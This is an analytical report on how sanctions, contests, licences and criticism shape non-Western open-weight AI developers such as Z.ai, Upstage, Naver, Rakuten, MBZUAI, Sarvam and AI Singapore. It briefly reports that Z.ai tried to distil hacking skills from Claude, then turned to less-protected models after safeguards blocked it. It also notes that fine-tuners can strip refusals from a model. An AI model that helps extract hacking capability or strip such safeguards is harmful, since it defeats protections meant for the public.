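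American companies can also limit distillation without persuading Chinese developers to stop. Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). In November Z.ai missed the planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of such safeguards, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot reportedly expects the usual six months between its major models to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power.

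Z.ai was apparently still trying to finish GLM-5.5 as soon as it could, so these delays had nothing to do with shame. Anthropic says that Z.ai had earlier tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to models that it considered less well protected. A wider Reuters review, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It found that, nine months after Anthropic's first accusation, Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways.

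Regulators and denied access could change how Chinese developers obtain training data and handle customers' information. They seem less likely to make a developer test for dangerous capabilities before publishing weights. The threatened sanctions concerned distillation, so a company that tested every model carefully could still face them.

Sanctions might make careful testing less likely. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the exporter tested first because publishing untested would gain it 15 but carried an expected loss of 20. Foreign customers accounted for 12.8 of that loss. If sanctions cut the exporter off from all of them, its expected loss would fall to 7.2, and it would publish without testing.

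## Developers in Korea, the Gulf, India, Japan and Southeast Asia

Most developers in Korea, the Gulf, India, Japan and Southeast Asia face no threat of American sanctions, so they have less reason to dismiss Western criticism as an attack by a rival. They also have less money than DeepSeek or Alibaba, and several depend on their governments for computing power. Several build on a Chinese or American model instead of training one from scratch. Governments that pay for AI often want a "sovereign" model, one that no foreign company can take away or control. A start-up in Seoul may therefore lose more if people suspect it of copying a Chinese model than if they find its model unsafe.

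### Upstage and the resemblance to GLM

In 2025 South Korea's science ministry started a contest to build a national AI model and chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. According to Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, the ministry wanted domestic models whose developers had done everything from design to main training, and it ruled out fine-tuned versions of foreign models.

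On 1 January 2026, two weeks before the first results, Ko Seok-hyun accused Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. Ko, who runs Sionic AI, another Korean start-up, had compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through each layer, and found them 96.8% similar in some places, as Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports. If he was right, Upstage had broken the contest's central rule.

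Upstage responded the next day. Its chief executive, Kim Sung Hoon, showed about 70 people from industry and government the model's training logs and checkpoints (copies saved during training), while about 2,000 others watched live on YouTube. According to Digital Today, he said the two models shared about 80,000 vocabulary entries, or 41% of Solar's 196,000, whereas related models usually share more than 70%. The overlap is a larger share of GLM's smaller vocabulary, about 53%, but that is still below 70%. On 3 January Ko apologised for going public before he had checked his claim properly. The science minister thanked both men and said he saw a bright future for Korean AI in the debate.

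Ko's company also withdrew the technical argument, in Korean and English, in Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. Ko had used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so almost any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. Take the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9). Their cosine similarity is

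(0.99 + 1.00 + 0.99) / 3.02 ≈ 0.99,

although the first list rises and the second falls. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average before comparing them, and for these two lists it is −1.

Sionic AI repeated the comparison with both measures and added two models: INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect made by fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently. The table gives the results for the layer with the highest cosine similarity in each pair.

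| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | about 0.02 |

On this evidence, Solar resembles GLM no more than Microsoft's model does. But Sionic AI warns that LayerNorm weights are too small a part of a model to establish its origin on their own. Kim said these weights made up only 0.0004% of Solar and that the other 99.9996% was therefore completely different from other models. That doesn't follow, because Ko had not examined the rest. The training records are better evidence for Upstage, because it would have been very hard to forge a consistent set of checkpoints in a day.

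A smaller complaint about credit turned out to be correct. On the Hugging Face page for Upstage's *Solar-Open-100B*, a user writing in Chinese pointed out that the code credited one version of GLM-4 but looked more like another. Upstage replied in English and agreed. It prepared a corrected file but then decided to keep the old file until it could delete it, because Hugging Face was about to add Solar to its own software with a newly generated credit.

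Koreans made the main accusation, organised the check and judged the result. They used methods that researchers everywhere share, but they did not need Western researchers to enforce the norm.

### What Korea's contest rewarded

Upstage advanced to the second round on 15 January, along with LG and SK Telecom. Experts had criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom cited other people's work. A vice-minister called this an ethical shortcoming, not a technical defect that could decide who passed, according to a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). The two companies may still have lost a few points, since another official said the evaluators' scores reflected every issue raised.

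Naver Cloud did much worse, even though it had disclosed what it borrowed. It said in its technical report that its video and audio encoders, the parts that turn images and sound into numbers for the language model, used unchanged weights from an existing open model. Those weights came from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver's scores were high enough to advance, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026), but the ministry eliminated it for lack of independence. Naver replied that it had its own encoders, too late for the evaluators to consider.

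Naver had behaved better than Upstage by the standards of research conduct, because it named its source. The ministry was enforcing a different norm and used Naver's disclosure as evidence. A developer could easily conclude that it should disclose less next time, although tests that compare weights would make that risky. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University objected to the rule itself. He told Digital Today that a country needs the right to modify and run a model independently, and that this does not require training every part from scratch.

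The exclusion did not ruin Naver's standing with the government. In September a Naver-led consortium beat SK Telecom's group to a state contract for a cybersecurity model (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity*, 2026).

Foreign opinion had a formal role in the second round, in August. The ministry based 25 of the 100 points on an index published by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm whose rankings developers around the world follow. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the start-up Motif, which had filled the vacant place, ranked tenth in the world on that index and first outside the United States and China. But Motif was the team the ministry eliminated. Motif then asked for the full scores, which *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) reports.

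| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif led on benchmarks by 1.9 points but trailed SK Telecom by 5 points among users. The ministry had also asked Artificial Analysis about complaints that teams were tuning their models to the tests. 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* that the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Each team that advanced gets the use of chips worth about 40 billion won over six months, which is more than any foreign reviewer could offer.

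The contest offered little reward for testing models for danger. The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, but LG beat SK Telecom by only 0.2 points in the expert assessment, which also covered much else. The January dispute did not stop Korean teams from using published Chinese designs either. Raschka notes in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that Upstage's next model uses an attention method from Kimi and that Motif's draws on DeepSeek V4. Borrowing a design was compatible with the ministry's rule because a team can still train its own weights.

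### Rakuten and DeepSeek's licence

The Japanese internet company Rakuten faced a similar accusation, with better evidence. On 17 March 2026 it announced Rakuten AI 3.0, a model with about 700 billion parameters. *Japan's 'Self-Developed' 700B AI Model* (Black & White Path, 2026) reports that Rakuten presented it as Japan's largest model and said the economy ministry had supported it. Within hours, developers found DeepSeek V3's name in the model's configuration file on Hugging Face. The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC reports that the number of layers and their width also matched. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, which rounds to 700 billion.

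Rakuten most likely started from DeepSeek's weights and trained them further. A matching layout does not prove copied weights, as the dispute over Yi showed, and Rakuten could have trained DeepSeek's design from scratch. But that would have been very expensive, and a company that had done it would probably have said so.

DeepSeek's MIT licence allowed Rakuten to change the model, sell it and give it a Japanese name, provided it kept the copyright notice and the licence text. KOCPC reports that Rakuten deleted the licence and added a NOTICE file, a common place to credit other people's work, and that this set off a controversy about "license laundering". Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* treats the deletion as a clear breach. The NOTICE file repairs the breach if it reproduces DeepSeek's copyright notice and licence text, because the licence doesn't require them to be in a file with a particular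 name.

Critics also objected to the claim that Rakuten had developed the model itself, but the MIT licence does not require anyone to mention DeepSeek in an advertisement. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 would have required a large enough product to display the model's name, so Rakuten's choice of base model also determined how much public credit it had to give.

Developers who read the public files put pressure on Rakuten, and the Chinese- and English-language press amplified it. Rakuten's most important audience was probably Japanese customers and the ministry. The model's Hugging Face page shows only 81 downloads in a month (Rakuten, 2026), so few people abroad seem to use it. The same page warns that the model may produce unsafe output and leaves safeguards to users. The controversy was about the model's origin, so it put no pressure on Rakuten to say more about the model's dangers.

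### K2 Think and its test scores

The most direct Western criticism of a developer's research concerned K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati technology company G42 launched it in September 2025. MBZUAI (2025) announced that K2 Think outperformed flagship reasoning models twenty times its size. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon disputed the evaluation, partly because some of the test questions were also in the training data.

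The complaint concerned honest reporting of results, and academics made it in English about another academic institution. A university that wants to recruit researchers and publish papers has good reason to care about such a complaint. The problem was also easy to fix without withdrawing the model.

The next version, released in January 2026, addressed that part of the criticism. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* lists decontamination against important benchmarks among the improvements to the training data. The new version also replaced Qwen with the university's own 70-billion-parameter model, for which *K2* (2025) promised the weights, training code, data composition, intermediate checkpoints and evaluation software. Outsiders can therefore check far more of the university's claims than they could in September.

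The timing fits a response to the Zurich researchers, and the university may well have added decontamination for that reason. But filtering out test questions is standard practice, so it might have done this anyway. Criticism is a weaker explanation for the new base model, which appeared only three months after K2 Think and must have taken considerable planning. MBZUAI (2026) presented K2 Think V2 as a milestone for the country's technological sovereignty, a goal that would have favoured replacing Qwen even if every score in the first announcement had been sound.

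### Sarvam and its critic in Silicon Valley

Criticism of the Indian start-up Sarvam was about low download numbers, not either kind of norm. Sarvam had already won a place in the government's AI programme when it released Sarvam-M in May 2025. It made the 24-billion-parameter model by training Mistral Small, a French open-weight model, on Indian-language data. Deedy Das, an investor at the American firm Menlo Ventures, posted that people had downloaded it only 23 times in two days and called this "embarrassing", according to Outlook Business' *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu Weighs In on Sarvam-M*. He added that a model by two Korean students had reached about 200,000 downloads in a month. StartupTalky gives 334 downloads for Sarvam-M's first two days, perhaps because someone checked the counter later, but that is also low.

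According to Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model*, Das thought the company had wasted its effort because nobody was asking for a slightly better Indian-language model of that size. He did not accuse Sarvam of hiding its source or skipping a safety test. Das wrote in English from the United States, but the debate soon spread to India. Within a week, Agarwal (2025) asked in *Can Sarvam justify its $53 mn backing and govt mandate* whether Sarvam deserved its investors' money and its role in the state programme. Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan called the model a stepping stone towards sovereign AI, and a colleague posted examples of it answering engineering entrance exam questions in Hindi.

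*Silicon Valley critic takes U-turn on Indian startup Sarvam AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Das wrote in February 2026 that he had been wrong. He now praised Sarvam's prices and its speech and text-recognition models for Indian languages. These are different products from Sarvam-M, so he may not have changed his mind about that model. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, still welcomed the reversal as praise from one of the company's harshest critics, so foreign approval was useful to people at home, as it had been with DeepSeek.

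It is harder to find a decision that Das's criticism changed. Sarvam later released larger models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which a post on the Indian forum Medial describes as built in India. But before Das complained, the government had already chosen Sarvam to build an indigenous model, and that contract is enough to explain the larger models.

### SEA-LION's change of base

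AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, as part of a government effort worth S$70 million. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, told developers that SEA-LION was not a frontier model competing on global leaderboards. Its purpose was to understand the region, so praise from researchers in California was never the main measure of its success.

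Earlier versions of AI Singapore's model included one built on Meta's Llama and another on Google's Gemma. In November 2025 AI Singapore adopted Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which covers 119 languages and dialects, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). With technical support from Alibaba Cloud, AI Singapore trained it on about 100 billion more tokens of Southeast Asian text and ran the evaluation. Alibaba Cloud says the resulting model can run on an ordinary laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

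AI Singapore disclosed its use of Qwen in the model's name, Qwen-SEA-LION. The model card for a later version, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, also lists the underlying Qwen model, the source of its tokenizer and the state body that funded it. Singapore had not made independence from foreign weights a condition of funding, so AI Singapore did not suffer for the same disclosure that led Naver to lose its place in South Korea's state-backed programme.

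Language coverage and Alibaba's technical help are the most likely reasons for the change, and neither depends on what the wider research community thinks of Alibaba. Unless AI Singapore's further training changed them, SEA-LION also inherited the refusals of its base model, Qwen, and the political omissions that researchers measured in it, even though Chinese rules don't apply to a public body in Singapore.

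### Who signed in Seoul

None of these five disputes and decisions was about testing for dangerous capabilities, though a few companies from the same countries had promised to do such tests. According to the UK government, four of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul Commitments in May 2024 came from outside both China and the West: Naver and Samsung Electronics from Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

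By December 2025 two of the four, Naver and G42, had published the policies they promised, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists the Technology Innovation Institute, which releases the open-weight Falcon models, among six signatories that had agreed to the commitments but not yet published a framework. It does not list Samsung in either group.

The other five without a framework were Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral and Inflection AI. All but Inflection are known for open-weight models, as is the Emirati institute. This fits the idea that promising to withhold dangerous models is a bigger sacrifice for open-weight developers than for others. It can't be the whole explanation, because Meta and Nvidia also publish weights and had produced frameworks. Geography explains even less, since Naver and G42 had published frameworks while Mistral, in Paris, had not.

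Upstage, Rakuten, Sarvam and AI Singapore appear on neither list. Critics could ask them to test for dangers but could not accuse them of breaking a promise, which is often the easiest criticism to make. G42 had a framework, but the dispute over K2 Think was about its math and coding scores.

### Uploaders with no name to protect

Unlike the developers above, many people who publish modified models don't have a name that customers, ministers or students recognise. In August 2026, for example, an account named scalejade published a copy of Qwen-SEA-LION, which the hosting company Featherless lists in *qwen-sea-lion-v4-32b-it* (2026). The description credits AI Singapore and Qwen. Such credit can survive without enforcement, because people search for the famous name and an uploader who removed it would get fewer downloads. But the name doesn't guarantee that the files are unchanged.

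Criticism has little hold on someone who can simply open another account. Let *L* be the standing that an uploader would lose under the present name, *K* the cost of starting again under a new one, and *p* the chance that the relevant people learn of a breach. The uploader can avoid any loss larger than *K* by changing names, so criticism deters a breach worth *G* only if

*p* × min(*L*, *K*) > *G*.

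As an invented example, suppose *p* is 0.5, *L* is 20 and *G* is 3. A company that cannot change its name has an expected loss of 10, which is more than *G*, so it holds back. An anonymous uploader who could replace the account at a loss of 1 would have an expected loss of 0.5. Certain exposure would raise that only to 1, and angrier critics would not change it. A pseudonym with years of respected work behind it is more like a company's name, because its owner could not easily replace it.

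In principle, upstream licences reach further than community opinion because they apply even to people who don't care about their reputation, but someone has to enforce them. A company such as Rakuten has lawyers, and customers who ask questions, so it has reason to add a missing licence notice, while an anonymous uploader risks little more than a takedown. The most common open licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, also don't restrict harmful uses, so someone could train a model to write malware without breaching DeepSeek's licence.

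The choice of base model constrains small developers more firmly. Most cannot afford to train a large model, so they depend on what a few companies publish. Korean officials worried about this dependence when they designed their contest, and Asia Business Daily questioned whether Naver could maintain its model if Qwen withdrew permission to use the encoder. Alibaba could not delete the copies Naver already had, but it could withhold the next version.

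Alibaba held back the strongest version of Qwen 3.6, and AI Singapore built its later SEA-LION model on the published 27-billion-parameter version. Whatever its reasons, Alibaba also kept the larger weights from every other fine-tuner who wanted them, including those critics could not identify. Similarly, if a developer filters hazardous knowledge out of a base model's training data, every copy of the model lacks that knowledge, whereas any fine-tuner can remove the model's refusals.

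Small developers can also change suppliers, as AI Singapore did when it moved from Llama and Gemma to Qwen. If Alibaba withheld a model because it was dangerous, these developers would only have to wait until DeepSeek, Z.ai or someone else published an equally strong one.
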